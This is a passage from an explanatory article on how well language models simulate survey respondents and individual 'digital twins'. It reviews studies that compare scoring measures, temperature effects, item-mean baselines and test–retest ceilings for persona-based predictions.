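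The distance can also fall sharply even if the simulated residents don't resemble the real ones individually. On the question about car-free Sundays, two of the council's four residents answered 30 and two answered 70. If a model always answers 50, every answer has to move 20 points to match the residents' distribution, so the distance is 20. If a higher temperature spreads the answers evenly over 30, 50 and 70, only the third at 50 has to move, and the distance falls by two thirds, to 6.7. Yet chance alone decides which simulated resident gives which answer.

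Exam questions are an even more favourable test, because a researcher can read the probabilities of the options directly and no answer can come out garbled. Säuberli and colleagues fitted their temperatures to the same human answers they used for the evaluation, so their results are the best that temperature could achieve on those questions. The larger models were far too confident at first and needed the highest temperatures, but after adjustment they generally came closer to the human distributions than the smaller models did.

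The remaining error was mostly about wrong answers. Pupils who get a question wrong tend to choose particular options, and the models were poor at predicting which. In one example, many pupils chose a wrong option that a small Qwen model gave almost no probability. This weakness is why so few models beat a baseline that treats all the wrong options alike. Changing the temperature can't correct it, because the model's ranking of the options stays the same.

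These results and the word associations suggest that a higher temperature can correct a distribution that is too narrow, provided that the model already ranks the possible answers roughly as people do. If the ranking is wrong, a higher temperature also adds answers that people would not give. It does not give a simulated person a stable opinion in either case.

### When the answers are already too varied

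Model answers can also be too varied. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, gave GPT-4.1 the images and questions from 29 real studies in which a total of 2,073 people chose between designs for websites, apps and other products. Over the 78 choices in these studies, the model's answers were spread more evenly than the human ones.

The measure was entropy, scaled so that 1 means all designs were equally popular and 0 means everybody chose the same one. It averaged 0.93 for the model and 0.86 for people. With only two designs, those values would mean splits of about 65 to 35 and 72 to 28. The model made the designs look more evenly matched than they were, which could mislead a designer who wants to know whether users have a clear favourite.

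Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 should have reduced the variety of answers, but entropy stayed at 0.94, probably because of how the model was prompted. Kuric and colleagues described the whole audience, with its mix of ages, education and personalities, and had the model write the answers of 20 participants at a time. The model could then vary the answers within a single piece of text without depending on random sampling.

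Prompts that described one person at a time produced the opposite error. Entropy fell to 0.28, equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5, and the distribution differed significantly from the human one in 91 per cent of the choices, compared with 44 per cent for the group prompt. Changing the prompt thus had a far larger effect than changing the temperature. Kuric and colleagues did not test temperatures above 1, because they expected little gain in diversity and a loss of coherence, so their study leaves open whether a higher temperature would have improved the results for individual personas.

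### Where the output breaks down

In practice, loss of coherence limits how far a researcher can raise the temperature. The problem is worse when the model writes more than one token, because each token is another chance to go wrong. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of making the answer incoherent, a hundred-token answer will be incoherent 63 per cent of the time.

In the business simulations, the share of runs that produced usable numbers often dropped sharply above a temperature of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues gave the model up to three attempts at each answer and left out runs that still failed, so their figures for high temperatures describe only the runs that succeeded. Some of the remaining output was in the right format but absurd. In one auction, no bidder would have paid more than 100 for the item, and at a temperature of 1 the minimum prices set by Llama 3.3 had a Wasserstein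 distance of 17 from the human ones. At 1.5, the distance was 6 followed by 20 zeros, which a single huge price is enough to produce. When the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning first, the distance at 1.5 was 16.

Murthy and colleagues likewise found that high temperatures mainly added invalid answers. They excluded two of their ten models from the colour task because at least 70 per cent of those models' answers, averaged over all the settings, contained no usable colour code. Counting only the valid answers can make a model look better than it is, while treating garbled answers as unusual opinions would be the opposite mistake.

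In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), raising the temperature increased the variance of the models' answers to survey questions and made them collapse onto one option less often, but more of the answers were invalid. The researchers settled on 0.9 as a compromise, and their broader conclusions about how well the models represented people were the same at the other temperatures they tried.

Raising the temperature sometimes affects the format of a model's responses more than its answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models with the emotional norms of different cultures, and most comparisons between temperatures showed no significant difference in the ratings. At higher temperatures, the model strayed from the requested template more often and added irrelevant text, but the scores within that text remained largely stable. One of the models, a reasoning model, accepted only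 its default temperature, so the researchers could not vary it.

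## Why can a simulated person score 75 per cent and still say little about the person?

Digital twins allow a stricter test than a comparison of distributions, because each simulated answer has one real answer to match. Researchers score the match in several ways, and the same predictions can do very well on one measure and fail completely on another.

### Five scores for twelve answers

The most common score is *accuracy*. For an item whose lowest possible answer is a and whose highest is b,

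accuracy = 1 − (average of |simulated answer − real answer|) / (b − a)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 83 per cent.

The table shows this score and four others for the item-mean baseline on the council's survey. The baseline predicts that every resident will answer 80, 50 and 20.

| Score | What it compares | Item-mean baseline |
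|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Distance between simulated and real answers | 86.7% |
| Pooled correlation | All twelve pairs of answers at once | 0.87 |
| Across-items correlation | One person's answers over the three items | 0.98, 0.87, 0.96 and 0.87 for A to D |
| Across-people correlation | One item's answers over the four people | Undefined |
| Ratio of standard deviations | Spread of simulated answers to an item, divided by the human spread | 0 |

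The baseline is wrong by 10 points each on the trees and the parking charge and by 20 on car-free Sundays. Subtracting the average error of 13.3 points from 100 gives the 86.7 per cent. The correlations in the second and third rows are high because most of the variation in the residents' answers is between items, but the baseline cannot rank any two residents on any item.

A predictor can also be less accurate than the baseline and still rank people correctly. Suppose its predictions are 20 points too low for every resident on the first two proposals and 20 points too high on the third. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, but it puts the residents in the right order on every item, and its across-people correlation is 1.

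Accuracy is also fairly high even for random answers. If every point on the scale is equally likely to be picked, a random answer is off by a quarter of the scale on average when the real answer is in the middle, and by half when the real answer is at either end. Random answers therefore score between 50 and 75 per cent, depending on what people said, and would average 67 per cent on the council's survey.

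### The Columbia mega-study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins on a much wider range of questions than earlier work had. They ran 19 new studies with members of the Twin-2K-500 panel, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. They registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance. A total of 1,784 people took part, many in several studies.

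Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. It answered the same new questions as that person. For comparison, Peng and colleagues also tried random answers, an "empty persona" (the same prompt with no personal information) and a persona with only 14 demographic facts.

| Source of the simulated answers | Accuracy | Across-people correlation |
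|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full personas improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over a prompt that contained nothing about the person. They improved it by 0.2 points over the 14 demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The correlation rose more clearly and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but it was still low. If answers are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.197 puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The twins' correlation may also be slightly inflated, because some participants saw different versions of a question and a model could predict some differences in their answers from the wording alone. The empty persona reached 0.080 this way,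 and the twins' predictions could draw on the same wording differences.

The twins' answers to an item varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full-persona twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the real person's, but only 0.175 from the empty persona's and 0.132 from the demographics-only twin's. The twin therefore answered much more like a generic person of the same age, sex, income and politics than like the individual who had answered 500 questions. The twins' average answers also differed from people's by 0.35 of a human standard deviation per outcome, which Peng and colleagues compare with the error from asking only about ten people.

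The correlation changed little across settings. The highest, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better. Correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills and technology, and lower for questions about politics and those where one answer is more socially acceptable than another.

### Why 500 answers barely moved the accuracy

For one outcome in the mega-study, how strongly people felt a lack of control, the full personas raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two people with similar demographics who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full-persona twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point in both cases, but only the full-persona twins are in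 the right order.

There is also a more general reason. Suppose that a twin's answers to an item have the right average, that their standard deviation is k times the human one, and that they correlate with the real answers at r. The average squared error, as a multiple of the human variance, is then

1 + k² − 2rk

The item-mean baseline has k = 0 and an error of 1. The error is smallest when k = r, where it equals 1 − r². With r = 0.2 that is 0.96, and taking the square root gives a typical error 2 per cent smaller than the baseline's. If the item mean misses people by 25 points out of 100 on average, the best possible use of this correlation would reduce the miss to about 24.5 points. Accuracy would rise from 75 to 75.5 per cent, which is too small a change to distinguish a twin that contains weak information about a person from one that contains none.

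The formula also shows a trade-off between accuracy and realistic spread. If the twins varied as much as people do (k = 1) but correlated with them at only 0.2, the squared error would be 1.6, and the typical error would be about 26 per cent larger than the baseline's. A twin with the full human spread beats the item mean only when r is above 0.5. A narrow spread is therefore a fault in a simulated sample, but a good predictor of individuals should produce one when it has little information about them. Raising the temperature to widen the spread would improve the ratio of standard deviations but make the individual predictions worse.

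### Two more favourable reports

The first test published with the Twin-2K-500 data was much more encouraging. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, surveyed each participant for nearly two and a half hours over four waves. They held back the answers to a set of classic experiments on biases in judgement, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, and built twins from the other answers. Participants repeated the experiments in the last wave, which measured how well people match their own earlier answers.

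The twins' accuracy on the held-back questions was 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the participants' own retest accuracy. That is slightly lower than the 75 per cent in the mega-study, even though four of the six people who created the data set also worked on the mega-study and both projects used the same formula. The questions differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the change in verdict came from what each figure was compared with. The 72 per cent looks close to the best possible score when compared with the retest, while the mega-study's 75 per cent looks like almost no improvement on the 73 per cent from a prompt with no personal information. Peng and colleagues point out that the first test had no demographics-only comparison, and that the language model may have read about such well-known experiments in training.

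The best-known favourable figure is also a share of retest accuracy. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and gave the transcripts to a language model. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, beliefs and living circumstances, and answered it again two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues report that, in the original version of the work, the simulations reproduced the first set of answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did.

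In 2026 Park and colleagues rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and published many more comparisons. Accuracy here means the percentage of answers that match exactly, because many questions have categories rather than a scale. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Prediction for 150 survey questions | Exact matches | Share of retest | Progress from most common answer to retest |
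|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview, older model (GPT-4o) | 65.6% | 82% | 31% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everybody already scores 75 per cent of the retest figure, without distinguishing between any two people. A score of 82 per cent is therefore less than a third of the way from that baseline to the retest figure, and 92 per cent is about two thirds of the way.

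Even so, the improvement is real, and the choice of score does not explain all of the disagreement with the mega-study. In Park and colleagues' data, adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt raised accuracy by 12 points over demographics alone, compared with 0.2 points in the mega-study. The newer model is not the main reason for this larger gain either, since GPT-4o gained 12 points from the same information. Across people, the estimated correlation between the opinions underlying simulated and real answers was 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions. Such estimates are usually higher than correlations between the answers themselves.

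A more likely explanation is that the interviews covered much of the same ground as the survey. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled an interview question. The interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, somebody who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The mega-study asked about new situations, for which 500 answers about personality, reasoning and money provided much less information.

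### The same choices, correlated two ways

Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money. They decided, for example, how much to give to a stranger, how much to entrust to a partner and how much to put into a common pot. The researchers first correlated each person's five choices with the simulated ones, then correlated the real and simulated choices across people within each game.

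| Information in the prompt | Across-items correlation | Across-people correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Short self-description | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Survey answers | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The first column would suggest that two hours of interview make a simulation worse, and the second that they make it slightly better. As Park and colleagues note, the across-items figure largely reflects knowledge of which games elicit larger amounts. A short self-description was enough for that, but it contained almost nothing about who was more generous than whom. Changing the model made little difference to the interview simulations' across-people correlation, which averaged 0.09 over the games with GPT-4o and 0.11 with Claude Opus 5.5.

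Zhang and Ma likewise found that correlations across items were consistently higher than correlations across people. Peng and colleagues use this difference to explain why their average correlation was much lower than the figures in Park and colleagues' original report, which were calculated across each participant's answers. They argue that correlations across people are more often what's needed by social scientists, who want to know which people are more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product.

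A high across-items correlation can still contain some information about the individual. On personality, for example, one person may be much more outgoing than organised and another the reverse. Park and colleagues compared simulated and real scores on five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The across-items correlation was 0.73 for simulations based on demographics and 0.83 for those based on the interview, so the interview helped to recover which traits were high in each person. But 0.73 is a poor result for simulating an individual, because the average error with demographics was 0.65 points, the same as from giving everybody the sample's average on each trait.

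Correlations also don't measure errors in level or spread. Simulations based on interviews and on survey answers recovered people's trait patterns about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But the interview simulations had a larger average error, 0.57 points against 0.49, because they misjudged people's general level more and exaggerated the differences between each person's high and low traits.

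### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

Peng and colleagues do not conclude that their twins are useless. They compared them with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program that builds its predictions from many small decision trees. Unlike a twin, XGBoost must be trained on some people's answers to a question before it can predict other people's. For each of 106 outcomes, the researchers trained it on the answers of 50 to 650 participants and the same background information that the twins had, then tested it on the remaining participants.

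XGBoost needed about 180 respondents to match the twins' across-people correlation. A researcher with a new question could therefore use the twins to rank people about as well as a study of 180 participants would allow, without asking anyone the question. Even with 650 respondents, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Part of the twins' weakness may therefore come from the 500 answers, which are weak predictors of how people will respond to these particular questions, rather than from how the language model uses them.

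Such a ranking is useful for some decisions but not others. Suppose the council has twins of 1,000 residents and invites the 100 whose twins are keenest on car-free Sundays to help organise them. With a correlation of 0.2 and roughly normal answers, those 100 people would on average be about a third of a standard deviation keener than the town average, and about 64 of them would be keener than average. That would help the council recruit organisers, but the ranking would be a poor basis for judging what any one resident thinks, since more than a third of those invited would be less keen than average.

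The advantage is also smaller on the other scores. XGBoost needed only about 75 respondents to match the twins' accuracy. A council that had asked 180 residents would know the town's average to within about 0.07 of a standard deviation, whereas the twins' averages in the mega-study were typically wrong by 0.35.

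## How much of the difference between people is stable, and how much do models recover?

A low correlation across people can come from inconsistency in their answers as well as from a model's errors. If people answered partly at random, even a perfect twin would correlate weakly with them, and the mega-study's average of 0.197 might be close to the highest correlation possible. How close it is depends on how well people's answers agree with their own earlier ones.

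### Taking a deviation apart

In the response model, a deviation from the item mean consists of a person effect, a person-by-item effect and occasion noise. Generalizability theory, developed by Cronbach and colleagues, separates these parts by comparing pairs of answers that share different ones. Suppose the council's residents answer all three questions in May and again in June. Person B's deviations on the trees in May and the parking charge in June share only B's person effect. B's two deviations on car-free Sundays also share a person-by-item effect, B's particular liking for that proposal. If deviations agree over time much better on the same item than on different items, people have stable views about particular items.

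Ahn and colleagues did this with Twin-2K-500. The fourth wave of that dataset repeated 88 questions and put each participant in the same experimental conditions as before (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Twin-2K-500*, which predates their *Database Report*). From these questions, Ahn and colleagues took 49 items with ordered answers and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Some items were alternative versions of one question, so each of the 2,058 participants answered 37 items twice, typically about four weeks apart.

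Ahn and colleagues used a standard statistical method to estimate all the parts at once. The table shows what their estimates imply for each kind of pair. Deviations are in points and covariances are in squared points.

| Pair of deviations from one person | What they have in common | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different items, different occasions | Person effect | 43 | 0.06 |
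| Same item, different occasions | Person effect and person-by-item effect | 414 | 0.61 |
| An answer with itself | Everything, including noise | 677 | 1 |

Subtracting each covariance from the one below it gives the three parts. The person effect has a variance of 43, the person-by-item effect 414 − 43 = 371, and noise 677 − 414 = 263. As shares of 677, with rounding, these are 6.4, 54.8 and 38.8 per cent. (The noise includes small shifts in a person's general level between occasions, which make up 1.3 of the 38.8 per cent.)

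The standard deviation is about 7 points for people's general levels, 19 for their stable views on particular items, and 16 for the variation in their answers from one occasion to another. Someone well above average on one item is therefore only slightly more likely than others to be above average on the next.

### How high could a correlation go?

Suppose a predictor knew each person's stable deviation on every item exactly and missed only the noise. Its squared correlation with a single real answer would be

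stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance) = 414 / 677 = 0.612

This is the test–retest ceiling, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.612, or 0.78. A person's earlier answer is a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.61, because it also contains noise.

Noise in the human answers can't explain most of the twins' weakness. The usual correction for this noise, dividing the correlation by 0.78, would raise the mega-study's 0.197 only to about 0.25. The correction assumes that people would have been as consistent in the mega-study as in Twin-2K-500, which nobody has measured.

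### Removing the item means from the score

To measure what a model contributes beyond the item means, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the real and the simulated answer. They then correlate the two sets of deviations over all pairs of person and item, and square the result:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (real answer − item mean) with (simulated answer − item mean)]²

The item-mean baseline has no deviations, so it contributes nothing on this measure, however accurate it is.

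The measure also penalises a model for getting the item means wrong. Predictions for the council's survey that rank the residents perfectly, but are 20 points too low on two proposals and 20 points too high on the third, have a de-meaned R² of only 36 per cent. Centring the predictions for each proposal on their own mean, instead of the human mean, raises the score to 100 per cent. This choice made little difference in the mega-study, where GPT-4.1 with full personas at a temperature of zero scored 4.44 per cent with the human means and 5.70 per cent with its own.

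A score of 4.44 per cent is so small that it might have nothing to do with individuals. Ahn and colleagues checked this with a *shuffling test*, in which they scored each person's answers against the predictions for another, randomly chosen participant in the same study. If the twins had differed only at random, shuffling would have made no difference to the score. In 10,000 shuffles, the score never exceeded 0.036 per cent, so the twins do contain information about the people they represent.

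A small part of the 4.44 per cent may come from differences in question wording between participants, since an empty persona still scored 0.10 per cent. Shuffling people would also break the link between wording and answers, so the shuffling test is more convincing alongside the empty persona's score.

### The item-mean baseline on real data

Ahn and colleagues compared models with the item-mean baseline in four data sets. They calculated each participant's baseline from other participants' answers only. Two of the data sets were the mega-study and Twin-2K-500. The third was four questions from the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys, for which Argyle and colleagues had obtained answers from GPT-3. The fourth was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science studies. Kolluri and colleagues had trained the model used there, Socrates, on the human answers from 170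 of these studies, and the table covers the other 40.

| Data set | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election studies | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline scored higher than the model in every data set, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. (The scoring rules differ slightly, so the rows are not comparable.) It also had a higher across-items correlation in the mega-study, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.35 for the model. The median would be a stronger baseline for accuracy than the mean, because it gives a smaller average error.

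These results make the retest comparison for Twin-2K-500 look less favourable. The model reached 89 per cent of the participants' own retest accuracy, but the baseline reached 93 per cent without distinguishing between people who saw the same question.

The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, which requires human answers to the question being predicted, and a researcher with a new question has none. But the baseline needs only a few answers. The average of ten people's answers has an error variance of a tenth of the variance between people, which would increase the baseline's typical error by about 5 per cent. In the mega-study, that would reduce the baseline's accuracy to roughly the model's.

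Few researchers have made this comparison. In their review of 77 papers, Ahn and colleagues count 52 that report experiments and favour using models as stand-ins for people. Of these, 35 test nothing stricter than averages or other group-level results, 11 test distributions, and six test predictions for individuals over several answers. None of the six reports an item-mean baseline or its equivalent. (For Park and colleagues, the review covers the 2024 version, not the 2026 one with its row for the most common answer.)

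### What do the models recover?

De-meaned R² does not distinguish between a twin that captures someone's general level and one that captures their views on particular items. To separate the two, Ahn and colleagues split the human answers and the predictions into components in the same way, and also split the sum of the two. For any two quantities,

variance of the sum = variance of the first + variance of the second + 2 × covariance

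so the three sets of variances reveal how closely each predicted component follows the human one. *Recovery* is the amount of human variance that the predicted component can account for.

| Twin-2K-500 | Person effect | Person-by-item effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in deviations | 6.4% | 54.8% |
| Part recovered by the person's earlier answer | 88% | 58% |
| Part recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | 32% | 10% |

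The earlier answer is the fairer comparison, because it is also a single imperfect predictor. It misses two fifths of the person-by-item effect because a single answer is very noisy. The noise matters less for the person effect, where errors on different items partly cancel. Ahn and colleagues checked that the personas contained none of the earlier answers to these items, so the model could not have copied them.

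The model recovered people's general levels (their person effects) better than their views on particular items. But a twin that captured every person effect perfectly and nothing else would explain only 6.4 per cent of the variance.

### Policies and everything else

Recovery averages 10 per cent but differs greatly between kinds of question. Twenty of the 49 items come from one task, in which participants stated how much they supported ten policies and then estimated how much of the public supported each. The figures below are percentages of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

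| Questions | Items | Stable person-by-item effect | Recovered by earlier answer | Recovered by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 10 | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support | 10 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| All others | 29 | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

On the 29 other items, people's views were almost as stable as on the policies, and their earlier answers predicted a good deal of the variation in their later ones. The model recovered almost none of it. This is the strongest reply to the objection about noise, because it compares the model with the same people on the same questions.

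The other items come from experiments on judgement. The twins may have failed on these partly because they agreed with one another too much to show which people would answer differently. In one experiment, Toubia and colleagues found that every twin gave a favourable rating to a doctor's decision to operate. In another, about 45 per cent of people refused a vaccine that was risky but less risky than the disease, compared with 4 per cent of the twins.

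Policy questions are easier to predict because the personas include party, ideology and religion, which are related to opinions on many policies. Similarly, in the election data, GPT-3's answers explained 21 per cent of the variance between people in ideology and 19 per cent in party identification, but only 0.05 per cent in patriotism.

Better recovery did not require accurate averages, because a model can partly predict who supports a policy even when its estimate of overall support is wrong. For example, about 45 per cent of participants supported an increase in deportations, one of the ten policies, while 74 per cent of the twins opposed it.

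The contrast between participants' own opinions and their estimates of public opinion is harder to interpret, because they gave their opinions on a five-point scale and their estimates on a slider from 0 to 100. Either the topic or the scale could explain the contrast.

An independent study found broadly similar results. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's earlier answers in LISS, a long-running Dutch panel, and tested them on later answers. The personas brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one, especially on topics tied to stable attributes and values, but they still predicted individuals' answers with limited accuracy.

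### What raised the score, and what did not

Ahn and colleagues compared the mega-study's many versions of the twins to see what made a difference. The table gives de-meaned R² for GPT-4.1 with increasingly detailed personas. The summary persona replaces the individual survey answers with a short description that includes personality scores.

| Information in the prompt | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
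|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 2.21% |
| Summary | 2.50% | 3.69% |
| Full persona | 4.44% | 3.05% |

At a temperature of zero, the full persona scored twice as high as demographics alone, and the improvement was too large to be chance. The paper's subtitle, *Why Richer Persona Data Fail to Improve LLMs as Human Surrogates*, is therefore too strong, although the score was still a small fraction of the 61 per cent ceiling.

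Demographics recovered 3.1 percentage points of the variance through the person-by-item effect and none through the person effect. The full persona recovered 4.3 points through the person-by-item effect and 1.6 through the person effect. These results also complicate the idea that a persona mostly conveys someone's general level because its text is the same for every item.

Temperature had no consistent effect. Setting it to zero improved results with the full persona, as expected if sampling adds noise to each prediction, but worsened them with the summary. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering also made little difference. With the full persona at temperature zero, it scored 4.27 per cent when asked to reason this way.

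Newer models were no better on this measure either. With full personas and default settings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.4 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 2.2 per cent, compared with 3.05 per cent for GPT-4.1. All these models are about a year old or more, so the comparison does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Wider answers, worse predictions

The twins' answers also varied too little. On a typical item, the spread of GPT-4.1's answers was 63 per cent of the human spread in the mega-study, 58 per cent in Twin-2K-500 and 49 per cent in SocSci210. In the election data, it was about the same as the human spread, but this comparison used only four questions.

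Stretching the simulated distributions would not have fully corrected them, because they also differed from the human ones in shape. Ahn and colleagues split the squared distance between the human and simulated distributions into differences in mean, spread and shape. Shape typically accounted for about 30 per cent of the distance in the three larger data sets. As a check, they rescaled the human answers to the model's mean and spread and rounded them to the original scale. Across items in the mega-study, the lopsidedness of the original human distributions correlated at 0.75 with that of the rescaled distributions and at 0.40 with that of the model's.

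Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, widened the spread of answers but made the model worse on the other three measures. Peng and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-4.1 to reproduce the participants' Twin-2K-500 answers. In the mega-study, its spread rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but its de-meaned R² fell from 4.4 to 2.3 per cent. Recovery of the person-by-item effect fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and the average error in the item means rose from 9 to 20 points.

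In Twin-2K-500, too, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini had a wider spread but a de-meaned R² of only 0.9 per cent. In SocSci210, a version of Socrates scored 7.6 per cent on the studies it had trained on and 0.7 per cent on the others, where GPT-4o-mini scored 1.8 per cent without any such training. This suggests that the training taught Socrates patterns particular to the studies it trained on rather than a general way of telling people apart.

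These few attempts may not have been the best possible. Ahn and colleagues report that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 followed instructions less well than the original, which could by itself have made its predictions worse.

### How much depends on one retest?

The mega-study's participants answered each question only once, so the study provides no direct estimate of how stable their answers were. Ahn and colleagues therefore assumed the retest correlation of 0.61 from Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, the stable person-by-item effect makes up 48 per cent of the variance in the mega-study, and the full personas recovered 9 per cent of it.

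The borrowed figure could be too high, because participants in the mega-study responded to new situations, on which they may have had less settled views. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the correlation between people's first and second choices averaged only 0.44. With that value, the stable person-by-item effect would shrink to 31 per cent of the variance, and the model would have recovered 14 per cent of that effect. With a retest correlation of 0.3, the model would still have recovered only about a quarter of it.

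The figure could also be too low. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, uses a pooled value of 0.78 from published human retests. Using that value would reduce the recovered part to about 7 per cent. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the published retests may be of scores based on several questions, which are usually more reliable than single answers.

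Memory of the first answers may also have raised the retest correlation, and real changes of mind may have lowered it. "Stable" here means stable over about a month.

The analysis also covers only ordered answers with a fixed minimum and maximum. It leaves out most yes-or-no choices, unordered categories and open-ended answers, including the 40 purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500. A wider selection of 126 items gave a de-meaned R² of 6.2 per cent instead of 5.3, so the choice of items does not explain the low score. Scaling matters more. The figure was 0.9 per cent on the original response scales, because questions answered from 0 to 100 then outweigh those answered from 1 to 5.

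Some summaries of the study give different figures because an earlier version reported a main result of 3.05 per cent (the full persona's score at the default temperature) and a ceiling of 53.6 per cent (from the wider set of 126 items). That version also estimated the person and person-by-item shares from the size of the model's errors. The latest version estimates them from people's repeated answers, a more direct measure of how people differ.

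### Are the personas or the models at fault?

The 61 per cent ceiling assumes perfect knowledge of a person's stable view on each item, which no persona contains. Someone's personality scores, income and politics may reveal little about how they judge a doctor's decision. If so, even a model that made the best possible use of the persona would fall far short of the ceiling.

To find out how much information the personas contain for predicting answers, Ahn and colleagues fitted a *ridge regression* to the same survey records. This is a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each item, they trained it on four fifths of the participants and predicted the answers of the rest.

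| De-meaned R² | Language model | Ridge regression | Retest ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 61% |
| Mega-study | 4.4% | 9.0% | 61% (borrowed) |

The regression had an important advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. The language model had to infer from the text alone how traits such as age or thrift might affect the answer. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a reference point rather than a fair competitor.

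The regression explained 15 per cent of the variance in Twin-2K-500, so the records contain at least that much usable information, and the language model left much of it unused. The regression still fell far below the ceiling, which suggests that the records lack most of the information needed to reach it, although a more flexible method might extract more from them.

The mega-study's twins look very poor compared with the ceiling, but they did about half as well as the regression without seeing any answers to the new questions. The comparison with the ceiling matters to someone who wants to replace a respondent, while the comparison with the regression is more relevant to someone deciding whether a better model or prompt could help.

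There is some direct evidence that better use of the same records helps. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) studied the purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500, where participants see a product and its price and say whether they would buy it. The researchers replaced the full survey record with answers to seven questions about spending restraint and a taste for unusual brands, and added rules for when each trait should affect the decision. They used an automated procedure to choose the questions and rules from 20 people's decisions on 20 products, then tested the result on 30 other people and 20 other products.

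GPT-5.4-nano correctly predicted 57 per cent of the decisions in the third wave and 56 per cent of the repeated decisions in the fourth when given the full record, and 62 and 63 per cent when given the reorganised record. The larger GPT-5.4, given the full record, was not detectably better than GPT-5.4-nano given the reorganised record. Participants made the same decision both times in 85 per cent of cases.

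The new prompt added no facts about the person, so the full record must have included useful information that the model had not used well. But the test was small, and the rules came from other people's purchases, which gave the new prompt some of the same advantage as the ridge regression. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model got better at telling thrifty people from extravagant ones or only came closer to how often people buy in general.

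## Can personas or training on human data supply the missing differences?

Raising the temperature makes every simulated respondent more erratic without giving any of them a lasting view. To produce lasting differences, the model needs different input for each respondent, such as a description of a person or a record of their earlier choices. More variety alone is not enough, since irrelevant sentences in the prompt increased variety more than personas did in Murthy and colleagues' colour study.

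Different input could get three things right: the *spread* of answers to each question, the *relations* between answers to different questions (such as whether supporters of car-free Sundays also accept a parking charge), and the *matching* of answers to people. If the council's four digital twins gave the same four rows of answers as the residents, but each row came from the wrong twin, the spread and relations would be perfect but the matching would be wrong.

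### 14,000 Europeans and their simulated counterparts

Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès measured all three in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They took 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and turned 31 facts about each person into a persona. The facts were the person's country, nine circumstances such as age, income and health, and 21 answers about personal values, such as how much the person cares about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person, with each question in a separate call so that one answer could not influence the next.

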